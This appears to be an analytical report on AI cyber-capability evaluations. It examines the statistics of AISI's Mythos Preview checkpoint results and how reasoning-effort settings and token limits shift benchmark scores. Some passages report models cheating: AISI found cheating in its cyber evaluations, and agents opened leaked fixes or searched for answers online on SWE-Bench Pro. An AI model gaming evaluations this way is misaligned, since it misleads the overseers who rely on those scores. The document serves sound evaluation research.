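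The May count may instead belong to a different model. The Decoder's May article names "GPT-5.5-Cyber", OpenAI's less restricted variant, in its caption and description of AISI's chart for The Last Ones. If the name came from a label in the chart, AISI may have retested the range with that variant. But AISI's text calls the model GPT-5.5 throughout. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI just broke every benchmark for autonomous cyber capability* does too, and mentions GPT-5.5-Cyber only as a model that the security company Palo Alto Networks had tested itself. The Decoder may therefore have named the wrong model.

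### Whether chance could explain the result

Six completions are twice as many as three, but ten attempts are very few. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, shows how easily chance could produce such a gap. The two Mythos checkpoints made 20 attempts at The Last Ones and finished 9 of them. If the checkpoints were equally able, the 9 completions would be scattered at random over the 20 attempts, and the probability that exactly *k* of them fell to the older checkpoint would be

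C(10, *k*) × C(10, 9 − *k*) / C(20, 9),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. There are 167,960 ways to place the 9 completions, and in 31,060 of them the older checkpoint gets three or fewer. That is 18.5%. A gap this large in the other direction is equally likely, so the two-sided *p*-value is about 0.37. In other words, two equally good checkpoints would differ by at least this much more than a third of the time.

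Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if the *p*-value is below 0.05. With 3 completions for the older checkpoint, the newer one would have needed 9 out of 10 for the difference to be significant.

The checkpoints may still differ in ability, because ten attempts each are usually too few to detect even a large improvement. If the true completion rates were 30% and 60%, Fisher's test would give a significant result only about 12% of the time. To detect that difference 80% of the time, AISI would need about 42 attempts per checkpoint by the usual approximation, or closer to 50 with Fisher's test, which is more conservative. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, which is a practical reason to stop at ten.

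The evidence favours the newer checkpoint but is not conclusive. If we assume beforehand that every completion rate is equally likely for each checkpoint, there is about a 90% probability that the newer one has the higher rate on this range. The size of the difference is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 7% to 65% for the older checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the newer one.

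The newer checkpoint's lead over GPT-5.5 has the same weakness, and its *p*-value depends on which of the three GPT-5.5 counts is used. The *p*-value is 0.37 with the May count of 3 in 10, 0.17 with 2 in 10, and 0.06 with the 1 in 10 in OpenAI's system card. Choosing the lowest count because it came from the launch documents would make the lead look much stronger.

### What the second range and the step counts add

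Cooling Tower strengthens the case for a real difference. The newer checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and the older one never did. Assuming the older one also had ten attempts, the *p*-value for this range alone is 0.21. In a combined test that keeps the total on each range fixed, equally good checkpoints would split the 12 completions on the two ranges at least as unevenly as 9 to 3 about 7% of the time. This is above the usual 5% threshold, and nobody planned the test in advance, but it is considerably stronger evidence than the result from The Last Ones alone.

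A model has to complete a chain of steps, so a single hard step can stop most of its attempts. A checkpoint that happened to be better at that one step could double its completions without being a better attacker in general. The second range is also evidence against this explanation, because the same narrow improvement is less likely to help on a different network.

Step counts also separate near misses from attempts that failed early. The older Mythos checkpoint did all 32 steps in each of its three completed attempts, or 96 in total. It averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, or about 220 in total, so its seven failed attempts averaged roughly 18. GPT-5.5 had a similar average with only two completions, so its failed attempts must have got slightly further, to about 19 or 20 steps. The two models were level in April by average steps, although the Mythos checkpoint had 50% more completions.

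The choice of measure also affects how large the May improvement looks. Suppose the newer checkpoint finished six times and its four failed attempts still averaged 18 steps. The average would then rise from 22 to about 26, an increase of a fifth, while completions doubled. AISI's May post charts the actual average but doesn't state it in the text.

However, ten attempts at 32 steps give fewer than 320 independent observations, because a model that gets stuck at step 18 usually has no chance to try step 25. McFadyen and colleagues group the steps into nine milestones, but these are also sequential. The step average is therefore quite uncertain. For the older checkpoint, its standard error must be at least about 2 steps, even if all seven failed attempts stopped at the same point. AISI's charts show only the lowest and highest attempts at each token budget. For readers to calculate the error,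 AISI would need to publish the step count for every attempt. AISI gave no average for Cooling Tower, so Epoch had to leave that result out of its index.

None of these numbers say much about how a model would do on other networks. Repeating an attempt shows how reliably the model can attack that particular network. It does not show whether the network is unusually easy or hard for the model. If testers run *n* attempts on each of *R* networks, the variance of the average completion rate, as an estimate for networks in general, is

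*b*²/*R* + *w*²/(*Rn*),

where *b* is the standard deviation of the true rate between networks and *w*² is the variance of a single attempt within a network. More attempts per network shrink only the second term.

For example, suppose the true success rates average 50% and vary between ranges with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Ten attempts on one range would give a standard error of about 25 points, and a thousand attempts would only reduce it to 20. One attempt on each of ten ranges would give about 16. AISI therefore needs more attempts to compare two checkpoints on The Last Ones, and more ranges to find out how well either would do elsewhere.

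Irregular's results suggest that the variation between networks is large. GPT-5.5 never solved 4 of the 11 CyScenarioBench challenges, so its 26% average implies a success rate of around 41% on the other seven. AISI's two ranges are also similar to each other, since both are small, undefended networks to which the model already has access. According to Anthropic's system card, the external testers' ranges contained outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials. A checkpoint could be much better at exploiting these weaknesses without being any better at attacking a well-maintained network.

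### AISI's conclusion about later checkpoints

From the May results, AISI concluded that "later iterations of the same model can also meaningfully change our estimates". This is clearly true of the estimates. In April, AISI's evidence was that no model could finish Cooling Tower and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about level. In May, one model, a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, could finish it and had twice as many completions as GPT-5.5 on the other range.

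AISI also presented the result as a capability jump between checkpoints, which is harder to establish. The range results make an improvement likely, and further training could explain it. But the size of the jump is very uncertain, and AISI's public account does not rule out that a change in the reasoning setting contributed. Cheating could also complicate the comparison. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and it did not say in either of its Mythos Preview posts whether any of the completed attempts involved cheating.

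A selection effect may also skew published cases towards large differences, including some that were partly luck, because a tester that gets much the same score from a new checkpoint has little reason to write about it. AISI claims only that such jumps can happen, so one real case would be enough to support that claim. But the Mythos case can't show how often a new checkpoint makes a difference of this size.

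If partners had the newer checkpoint from 7 April, retesting models after major updates would not have caught the problem, because there was no update. AISI would have needed to test the final checkpoint at launch, or at least to say in April that it had tested an earlier one. Both depend on the developer, who decides what testers receive and when. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI was able to test Mythos 5 but did not get its successor, Mythos 5.1, before release.

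## What reasoning-effort and thinking-budget settings change

An unstated effort level, as in AISI's two sets of Mythos Preview results, could matter more or less depending on what the setting does and how much it changes cyber scores. The setting works differently across developers, and even across models from the same developer.

### From the setting to the model's actions

In a cyber test, each request the scaffold sends to the model can include an effort level, along with the model's name and the record of the attempt so far. The scaffold normally sends the same level in every request, so the tester's single choice applies to every step of an attempt.

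A model has the same weights at every effort level. Developers train it to reason for longer or shorter depending on the level in the request. Anthropic's *Effort*, a page in its developer documentation, calls the level "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, Claude still thinks about a hard problem, but less than at high effort. It also makes fewer and terser tool calls, so in a cyber test it might run fewer scans before trying an exploit.

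Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* describes its effort levels in words. At low effort, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks; at high, it almost always thinks; at max, it thinks with no limit on depth. OpenAI also describes its levels in words, and recommends the second-highest, xhigh, for work such as security reviews. Like Claude, OpenAI's models adjust to the task, using fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones at the same level.

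Software can enforce a thinking budget, for example by interrupting the model's reasoning at the limit. Some developers have been moving away from such budgets. By May 2026, Anthropic had deprecated the numerical budget on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and recommended effort levels instead. *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 scored higher in maths, coding and science as its thinking budget increased, and that Gemini now takes a named "thinking level".

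OpenAI and Anthropic also let the tester set a hard cap on the total output of one response, including the reasoning. OpenAI warns that a model can hit this cap while it is still reasoning, in which case the customer pays for the tokens but may get no visible output. In a cyber test, the scaffold would then have no command to run, so raising the effort level without raising the cap could lower a score. OpenAI suggests initially leaving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. Anthropic suggests starting at 64,000 for Claude Opus 5 at its two highest effort levels.

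OpenAI has two other settings that are independent of effort. "Pro" mode makes the model do more work on each answer at any effort level. The other setting controls whether the model can use its reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, which GPT-5.6 models do by default and older models do not. Two testers could therefore both run a model at "high" effort and still give it different amounts of reasoning to work with.

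### Why "high" means different things

An effort level is a position on one model's own scale. The scales have different numbers of steps, and developers create the steps in different ways. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists several methods. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to follow an effort keyword in the prompt. DeepSeek trained specialist models with different length penalties and distilled them into DeepSeek-V4. Moonshot AI penalised Kimi K3 in training for exceeding a token budget on each problem, and Thinking Machines Lab gave its model Inkling a continuous effort value and a per-token penalty. These methods give no reason to expect one developer's "high" to match another's.

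GPT-5.6 has six levels, from none to max, and "high" is the fourth. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, has only none, high and max, which makes "high" the least reasoning it can do without switching reasoning off. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has a numerical scale. Raising it from 25 to 100 increased the model's average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, according to Wei et al., and used about 2.5 times as many output tokens. (These were not cyber tests.)

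Effort levels can also change between versions of a model. Anthropic warns that a given effort level doesn't produce the same amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 as on Sonnet 5, and advises customers to test the levels again when they switch. Claude Mythos Preview accepts max but not xhigh, so a tester who wants to run every model at xhigh has to make an exception for it.

If a request leaves the level out, the provider fills in a default:

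| Model | Level if the request omits it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI models before GPT-5.1 | medium |
| GPT-5.1 | none |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6.1 Sol | medium |
| Claude Opus 5 | high |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | medium |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | high |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, through Tinfoil | max |

The two oldest entries come from Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, and the last comes from Tinfoil, a service that hosts open-weight models. The newer OpenAI and Claude entries come from the developers' own documentation.

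A tester who uses default settings and switches from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 will also lower the effort from high to medium, and so may underestimate how much the model has improved. Comparisons between developers have the same problem, because testing each model at its default settings could mean comparing GLM-5.3 at its maximum effort with GPT-6.1 Sol at medium.

Coding tools can have their own default effort levels. According to the how-to site All Things How, Anthropic raised the default in its coding tool, Claude Code, to xhigh on the day Claude Opus 4.7 came out. The API default for the same model was high. Two testers could therefore have run Opus 4.7 at different levels without choosing to, if one used Claude Code and the other used the API.

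Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, checked the defaults of seven models in July 2026 and found that effort and thinking are separate settings on Claude models. For Claude Opus 4.8, the documentation gave high as the default effort but described thinking as off unless the request turned it on. A tester who only set the effort to high would therefore have tested the model without thinking. On Claude Fable 5, however, thinking is always on.

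Anthropic states that setting a model's default effort level explicitly gives exactly the same behaviour as leaving it out. Moon compared the two forms of request on Claude Sonnet 5, using 30 competition maths problems with five calls each. The model got 92.7% right with "high" in the request and 91.3% without it, a difference well within chance. The explicit requests cost about eight cents on average, against seven for the others (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.2 to 2.0 cents). However, the median costs were almost the same, and the explicit request always came first, so the order or the state of the service at that moment could explain the gap.

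### Vulnerability discovery at three effort levels

*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of effort on a cyber task while holding the model and scaffold fixed. In each of the benchmark's 60 tasks, the agent gets a program's source code and has to write an input that makes the program run a particular branch of that code, which is one part of finding vulnerabilities. The researchers built the tasks by fuzzing 16 real C and C++ programs, which means automatically feeding them huge numbers of varied inputs. When an input reached a branch that no earlier input had reached, they could turn that branch into a task.

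Each task has two versions. In one, the agent can run a checker that reports how close its current input comes to the target branch. In the other, it has only the source code and gets no feedback. A trial passes if the final input takes the target branch. If the input reaches the function that contains the branch without taking it, the trial fails, but the researchers record how far the input got.

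They ran Z.ai's GLM-5.1 in Claude Code at low, medium and high effort, with one trial per task and up to 24 hours for each. The table also includes the run from their main leaderboard, which used the model's default effort:

| Version | Effort | Missed the function | Reached the function only | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | low | 13 | 32 | 15 (25.0%) |
| With feedback | medium | 10 | 33 | 17 (28.3%) |
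| With feedback | high | 14 | 23 | 23 (38.3%) |
| With feedback | default | 11 | 35 | 14 (23.3%) |
| Without feedback | low | 26 | 30 | 4 (6.7%) |
| Without feedback | medium | 27 | 31 | 2 (3.3%) |
| Without feedback | high | 23 | 26 | 11 (18.3%) |
| Without feedback | default | 30 | 29 | 1 (1.7%) |

High effort has the best result in both versions. With feedback, it beats low effort by 8 passes, or 13.3 percentage points. The usual test for a difference between two proportions divides this gap by its standard error under the assumption that effort makes no difference:

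*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n*)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two pass rates, *p̄* is their average and *n* is the number of trials at each level. With *p*₁ = 0.25, *p*₂ = 0.383 and *n* = 60, *z* is 1.57 and the *p*-value is about 0.12. Fisher's exact test gives 0.17. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly −3 to +30 points, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a very large one. The researchers would have needed nearly 190 trials at each level to detect a true gap of 13 points 80% of the time.

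Because all three levels used the same 60 tasks, a paired test could be more sensitive, but it requires knowing which tasks the model solved at each level, not just how many. If the model solved the same tasks at high effort as at low effort, plus eight more, the *p*-value would be 0.008. If it gained 18 tasks and lost 10, the totals would be the same, but the *p*-value would be 0.18.

Without feedback, GLM-5.1 passed 7 more trials at high effort than at low effort (*p* = 0.10, Fisher's test). High effort did better than low in both versions, and combining them with the Mantel–Haenszel test gives a *p*-value of about 0.02. This is reasonable evidence that high effort helped GLM-5.1 on these tasks, but not of how much it helped. Across the two versions, the model passed 19 trials at low effort and 19 at medium, so the results show no sign of a difference between those settings.

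Shi and colleagues urge caution because medium effort did better than low effort with feedback but worse without it. They conclude that more effort does not consistently improve performance. Their caution is justified, but the reversal is weak evidence for that conclusion, since it consists of 4 passes against 2. A better reason for caution is that the experiment covers one model in one scaffold. The benchmark also stops well short of a full attack, as the agent never has to exploit anything.

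High effort seems to have helped the model satisfy the branch condition, but not reach the right function. With feedback, it reached the function in 47, 50 and 46 trials at low, medium and high effort. Once there, it satisfied the condition 32%, 34% and 50% of the time. Extra reasoning may help more with working out exactly which input satisfies a condition than with finding the right part of the code.

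A change of this size can reorder a leaderboard. At default effort, GLM-5.1 came last of the seven models that Shi and colleagues ran in Claude Code with feedback. Its score at high effort would have put it third, although the other models might also have scored better at higher effort. The scaffold mattered even more than effort. GLM-5.1 scored 23.3% with feedback in Claude Code at default effort, but only 1.7% in Terminus 2, a generic scaffold.

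### Effort levels in terminal and software tasks

The October 2026 study by Sun and colleagues covers far more models and levels, but none of its four benchmarks is a cyber test. Two consist of maths and science questions that the model answers in a single call. The other two use agents, which complete 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, much as in a CTF, and fix a sample of 44 real software problems from SWE-Bench Pro. The researchers ran eight models at most of their available levels, keeping the tasks, prompts and scaffold the same. Each agent had one attempt per task at each level.

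These are the success rates on Terminal-Bench, in per cent:

| Model | none | low | medium | high | xhigh | max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.7 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 74.2 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.3 | 57.3 | 64.0 | 70.8 | 75.3 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.4 | – | – | 71.9 | – | 71.9 |
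| Inkling | 42.7 | 31.5 | 29.2 | 36.0 | – | 37.1 |
| Kimi K3 | – | 77.5 | – | 80.9 | – | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2 | 56.2 | – | 64.0 | – | 69.7 |

Effort clearly matters for some models. GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 models, gained 21 points between low and xhigh effort. Terra and GLM-5.2 stopped improving at high, and Sol and Kimi K3 did worse above high. These declines could be due to chance. At xhigh, Sol failed eight tasks it had solved at high and solved five it had failed. If the two levels were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen more than half the time. Each task also has a time limit, so a model that reasons for longer has less time left to act.

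Claude Sonnet 5 did as well with no thinking as it did at xhigh, and much better than at low. The way the settings were applied may explain this. For "none", the researchers turned thinking off, while for the other levels they turned it on and set the effort. If they left effort at its default of high for "none", Sonnet 5 was working at high effort without thinking, so "none" was not a step below "low".

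Results on harder tasks suggest that effort can matter much more. Sun and colleagues also analysed published runs on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software-engineering tasks with four runs at each level. They calculated how often a model would succeed if it could retry once after a failure:

| Model | Success at low | Success at xhigh | Cost per task at low | Cost per task at xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
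| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% | 70.6% | $0.03 | $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% | 72.0% | $0.61 | $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% | 79.9% | $1.69 | $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% | 64.2% | $3.81 | $17.61 |

Luna looks very weak on these tasks at low effort, but at xhigh it does better than Sonnet 5. Effort might have a similarly large effect on cyber ranges, which are also long tasks, but this is only an analogy.

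Models sometimes failed tasks at a higher effort setting that they had solved at a lower one. On DeepSWE, Sonnet 5 solved 90 tasks at least once in four runs at high effort and 85 at xhigh. It solved 7 tasks only at xhigh and 12 only at high. Some losses would be expected even if the setting made no difference, because an agent that solves a task half the time will sometimes solve it in one set of runs and fail in the next. The researchers acknowledge that the losses were about as frequent as chance would produce, so they don't show that extra reasoning harmed the model on particular tasks.

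Evidence from other fields also suggests that more reasoning doesn't reliably help. Sun and colleagues cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which found that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs. *Parthenon Law* (Geng and Liu, 2026) found in tests on legal work that a larger reasoning budget helped only sometimes and could entrench a wrong approach.

The cost of effort is easier to establish. To separate it from the benefit of solving more tasks, Sun and colleagues compared costs only on tasks that a model solved at every effort level. On Terminal-Bench, going from low to xhigh multiplied the average cost of these tasks by 2.5 for Sol and 3.0 for Sonnet 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24 per task. Only part of the increase came from longer reasoning within each call. Sol also made about twice as many calls, 28.4 instead of 14.7, and each call processed the growing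 history again.

Turning reasoning off can be expensive for the same reason. On the Terminal-Bench tasks that Luna solved at every effort level, it averaged 21.5 calls with effort set to "none" and 5.4 at "low", and "none" cost 4.6 times as much. The number of reasoning tokens is therefore a poor guide to how much computation a test used.

### When more effort means more looking up

Higher effort also changed what the agents did. SWE-Bench Pro's original test environment contains each software project's history, which can include the real fix for the problem the agent is supposed to solve. Sol opened the real fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. Its success rate in this environment rose from 61.4% to 77.3% between those settings, which looks like a solid benefit from extra reasoning.

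Sun and colleagues then removed the history and restricted internet access. Sol scored 59.1% at both levels. It still tried to find answers online in 68.2% of tasks at xhigh and 9.1% at low, but the restrictions blocked these attempts. All eight models did worse in the corrected environment at their highest level. With only 44 tasks, the comparison could have missed a real benefit of several points, but most of Sol's apparent gain had probably come from finding the answer.

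Cyber tests may have the same problem. Solutions to public CTFs are often online, and models have cheated in AISI's tests. If a tester compares effort levels without checking for shortcuts, a model could score higher at xhigh partly because it looks for them more often.

### Settings that have no effect

A thinking budget changes a model's behaviour only if the model would otherwise exceed it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide an example from outside cybersecurity in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*. Their agents wrote programs to control simulated robots and revised the programs after seeing the results. The researchers ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code with budgets of 32,000 and 4,000 thinking tokens per request, which they labelled "high" and "low".

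The eightfold difference in budget had no visible effect on how much the model thought. It used a median of 420 thinking tokens per turn with the larger budget and 387 with the smaller. While writing the initial programs, it used a median of 17,800 tokens per session with the larger budget and 18,600 with the smaller. Few requests came near either limit.

The success rates still differed. The initial programs succeeded 41% of the time with the large budget and 57% with the small one, and after two rounds of feedback the figures were 81% and 74%. Chen and colleagues treat the two sets of results as repeated samples of the same model, so the differences indicate how much the results vary by chance. On that reading, they are not evidence that extra thinking makes first attempts worse or helps a model learn from its mistakes.

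A budget can still affect the score when the median call uses few thinking tokens. Suppose a cyber attempt takes 200 calls, each with an independent 1% chance of needing more than a budget of 4,000 thinking tokens. The chance that the budget cuts off at least one call is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. If the model works out a difficult exploit in those few calls, the budget could lower the score a lot while barely changing the median. To find out whether a budget matters, a tester should count how many calls reach it.

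A setting can also fail to reach the model. Docker's agent framework has a thinking-budget option that some providers, including xAI and Mistral, ignore. A tester who used this option to compare several budgets on one of those providers' models would run the same configuration each time. Any differences between the scores would be due to chance, and similar scores would look like evidence that thinking doesn't help.

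In the robotics study, effort levels also varied unintentionally. The researchers did not set Claude Code's effort level, so each computer used its own configuration. The local machine's settings specified xhigh, while the remote machines kept no record of their level. Of the sessions that Chen and colleagues labelled "Opus 5, xhigh", only 64% are confirmed in the logs as running at xhigh, and another 13% ran at high. Among the sessions labelled "Opus 5, low", 12% ran at xhigh effort, because "low" referred to the thinking budget. Most Claude Fable 5.1 sessions on the local machine ran at medium.

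Testers can sometimes catch such mistakes by inspecting the model's responses. When Moon sent requests without an effort level to the three GPT-5.6 models, each response included the level that the API had applied, which was medium. The responses from Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 contained no thinking, but Moon could not tell whether thinking was off or the models had skipped it because the test question was easy.

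## How reasoning effort interacts with the token limit

A higher effort level can lower a model's score even if the extra reasoning is useful. Reasoning tokens count toward the token limit, so a model that reasons longer before each action may run out of tokens before it finishes the task. A comparison of effort levels therefore holds only for the token limit the tester used.

### Fewer turns under the same limit

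Suppose a tester uses AISI's standard limit for narrow tasks, 2.5 million tokens. A turn is one call to the model and the action that follows. A model that uses 10,000 tokens per turn gets 250 turns, while one that uses 40,000 gets 62.

This difference can reverse the ranking of two models. In the following invented example, model A uses 10,000 tokens per turn and model B uses 40,000. B solves more tasks of every length if it has enough tokens:

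| Tasks | Turns needed | Solved by A | Solved by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 short | 50 | 36 | 38 |
| 30 medium | 100 | 18 | 24 |
| 30 long | 200 | 9 | 18 |

With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, A has enough turns for every task and scores 63%, while B runs out of tokens on all the medium and long tasks and scores 38%. With a limit of 10 million, B also gets 250 turns and scores 80% to A's 63%. If A and B were the same model at low and high effort, a tester who used only the lower limit would conclude that extra reasoning made the model worse.

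In practice, the tokens used per turn aren't constant, because the model rereads the record of its work at each call. Suppose each turn adds *h* tokens of commands and output to the record and uses *r* tokens of reasoning. If the scaffold discards old reasoning, *n* turns use roughly

*nr* + *hn*²/2

tokens. If it keeps the reasoning in the record, they use roughly

*nr* + (*h* + *r*)*n*²/2.

With *h* = 1,000 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, raising *r* from 1,000 to 8,000 reduces the number of turns by a tenth (from about 70 to 63) if the scaffold discards old reasoning, but by more than half (from about 50 to 23) if the scaffold keeps it.

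If the scaffold summarises older parts of the record, longer reasoning may trigger summaries more often, and each summary can lose details the model needs. One result in *PostTrainBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can train other language models, may be an example. GPT-5.1 Codex Max did best at medium effort. At high effort it used almost twice as many tokens and had to summarise more often, which the researchers believe is why it did worse. But GPT-5.3 Codex did better at high effort than at medium, using 2.8 times as many tokens.

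### Token limits and turn limits

Effort can also change how many turns a model takes. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) compared two benchmarks outside cybersecurity. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, higher effort made models write more but hardly changed the number of turns. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, higher effort made models both write more and take more turns.

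Some of the additional turns go into checking. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both its lowest effort level with reasoning on and its highest, Sun and colleagues found that the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. The extra checks can't have changed the outcome of those tasks, but they used part of the token limit.

Token limits and turn limits therefore penalise higher reasoning effort differently. Under a turn limit, a model can reason for longer before each action without using extra turns. Higher effort is a disadvantage only if it makes the model take more turns.

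*CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, found one large loss of this kind. It limited each attempt to 20 steps. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded 13.5% of the time at low effort and 3.0% at high effort, because it got stuck in repetitive reasoning loops that used up its steps. It hit the limit in 91.9% of its failed attempts. It was the only one of the ten models tested at both levels that did clearly worse at high effort. Five did significantly better, and four showed no clear change.

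The same benchmark shows why comparing different models is a poor way to measure the effect of effort. Models that used more reasoning tokens tended to have lower success rates (a correlation of about −0.7), even though raising effort helped half of them. Weaker models may reason for longer because they are stuck.

### How success rises with the limit

In a joint study of March 2026, AISI and Irregular measured how token and turn limits affect performance on cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. They tested models released by the end of November 2025 on a subset of their private tasks, and summarised old history so that the models could keep working. Larger limits helped both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, so with a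 10-million limit AISI would have recorded those tasks as too hard for them.

AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the limit added about the same number of percentage points. Its illustrative example is a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points over a 25-fold increase in tokens, or log₂ 25 ≈ 4.64 doublings, which works out to about 5.4 points per doubling. This rate was not measured for any particular model, and the rise must eventually slow because no model can score above 100%.

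The figure still gives a rough idea of how much higher effort has to help. Suppose that raising effort multiplies the tokens needed for every success by *m*. Under a fixed limit, this has the same effect as dividing the limit by *m*, and the model loses about

5.4 × log₂ *m*

percentage points. If *m* is 2.5, the loss is about 7 points, and if *m* is 4, it is about 11. The score rises only if better reasoning gains the model more than that. A multiple of 2.5 is realistic, since Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol's costs rose by this factor between low and xhigh on the Terminal-Bench tasks it always solved. The penalty disappears where the limit is so high that the model has stopped gaining from additional tokens.

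AISI cautioned that the joint study covered only cyber tasks, so the results may not apply to other fields. It also cautioned that the study had too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely and could not measure exactly how much the scaffold and the model each contributed.

In July, AISI reported that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human needs for the task. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and if higher effort uses more tokens for the same work, the same limit will cut off shorter tasks too.

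The token limit strongly affects AISI's estimates of time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, AISI estimates roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year is also about 60% steeper at the higher limit. The 14-hour estimate is probably an extrapolation, because AISI's longest narrow task took about 12 hours when it described the suite in May. AISI also wrote then that success rates without the 2.5-million limit were too high to calculate time horizons.

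AISI keeps the lower limit of 2.5 million tokens for comparability, but if a new model reasons more per turn than its predecessor, perhaps because its default effort is higher, it gets fewer turns within that limit. AISI did not state the effort levels in its May post, so readers can't tell whether this affected the trend.

### Success curves and plateaus

McFadyen and colleagues, whose June 2026 paper covers both cyber and other tests, recommend publishing a curve of scores instead of the score at one limit. For each attempt *i*, they record the final score *s*ᵢ, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the number of tokens κᵢ the model had used when it first reached that score. The curve for one attempt is

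*S*ᵢ(*t*) = *s*ᵢ if κᵢ ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise.

The overall curve *S*(*t*) is the average over all *N* attempts:

*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ᵢ(*t*).

If a model solves one task after 3 million tokens, solves another after 20 million and fails two more, *S*(*t*) is 0 below 3 million, 25% from there to 20 million, and 50% after that. A tester can therefore run long attempts once and work out the score for any lower limit, provided the model didn't pace itself according to the original limit. But the tester has to run the model again to find out how it does at low effort.

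The researchers also measure whether a curve is still rising when it reaches the limit, *L*:

*g* = [*S*(*L*) − *S*(*L*/2)] / log₁₀ 2.

This is the gain from the last doubling, converted into percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat a value below 1 as a plateau.

On AISI's 71 CTFs, all ten models' scores were still rising at the limit of 50 million tokens. However, the threshold for counting a score as rising is very low. Five attempts at each task make 355 attempts, so one success adds 0.28 percentage points to the score. Two successes after 25 million tokens are enough to bring *g* to 1.9. The scores had therefore not levelled off by 50 million tokens, but some models might have gained very little from a higher limit.

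On The Last Ones, the scores of three of the five models were still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview had plateaued. With five attempts at 32 steps, one additional step in a single attempt would give a *g* of about 2, so a plateau means that the model completed no new steps in any attempt after 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 stopped because it was not good enough to get further, and Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of the steps.

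In April, AISI had reported that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. AISI was testing the older checkpoint, which could explain the difference, but with so few attempts the difference could also be due to chance.

The effort setting is another possible explanation, but AISI has not published enough to check it. For their main tests, which did not include cyber tasks, McFadyen and colleagues state both the effort level (xhigh for Anthropic, high for OpenAI) and the thinking budget. They chose a budget of 16,000 tokens per call because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, reportedly peaks there. The cyber data came from earlier AISI tests. The paper gives the token limits and number of attempts for those tests, but neither it nor the AISI posts from March and April that it cites as sources give the effort level or thinking budget.

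Each cyber curve therefore shows how a model's score rises with tokens at one unknown effort level. At a higher effort level, each success uses more tokens, so the curve might start to rise later but reach a higher score. A plateau at one effort level doesn't mean that the model would plateau at the same score at another.

The unknown settings also make it harder to explain why newer models need fewer tokens. The paper's regression implies that the newest model would use around a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest to solve a CTF task of average difficulty. On the 27 tasks that every model solved at least twice, the figure is around 40%. The newer models may be more skilled and need fewer steps, or AISI may have run them at settings where they reason less.

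### How cost limits change comparisons

Some testers limit the money spent on each attempt, which combines the effects of token use and price. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) found that such a limit can change a ranking. In each of the benchmark's 920 tasks, which are based on real vulnerabilities, the agent has to find a vulnerability in a program, write an input that crashes the program, and fix the code. Each attempt had a limit of $10 and 90 minutes.

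With these limits, GPT-5.4 succeeded 65.9% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 37.9%. Without the cost limit, Opus 4.6 reached 62.6%, far above Gemini and close to GPT-5.4. But the researchers lifted the limit only for Opus, because its tokens cost much more. Gemini might also have improved, since its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, was tested on an earlier version of the benchmark and its score was still rising as spending went from $5 to $10.

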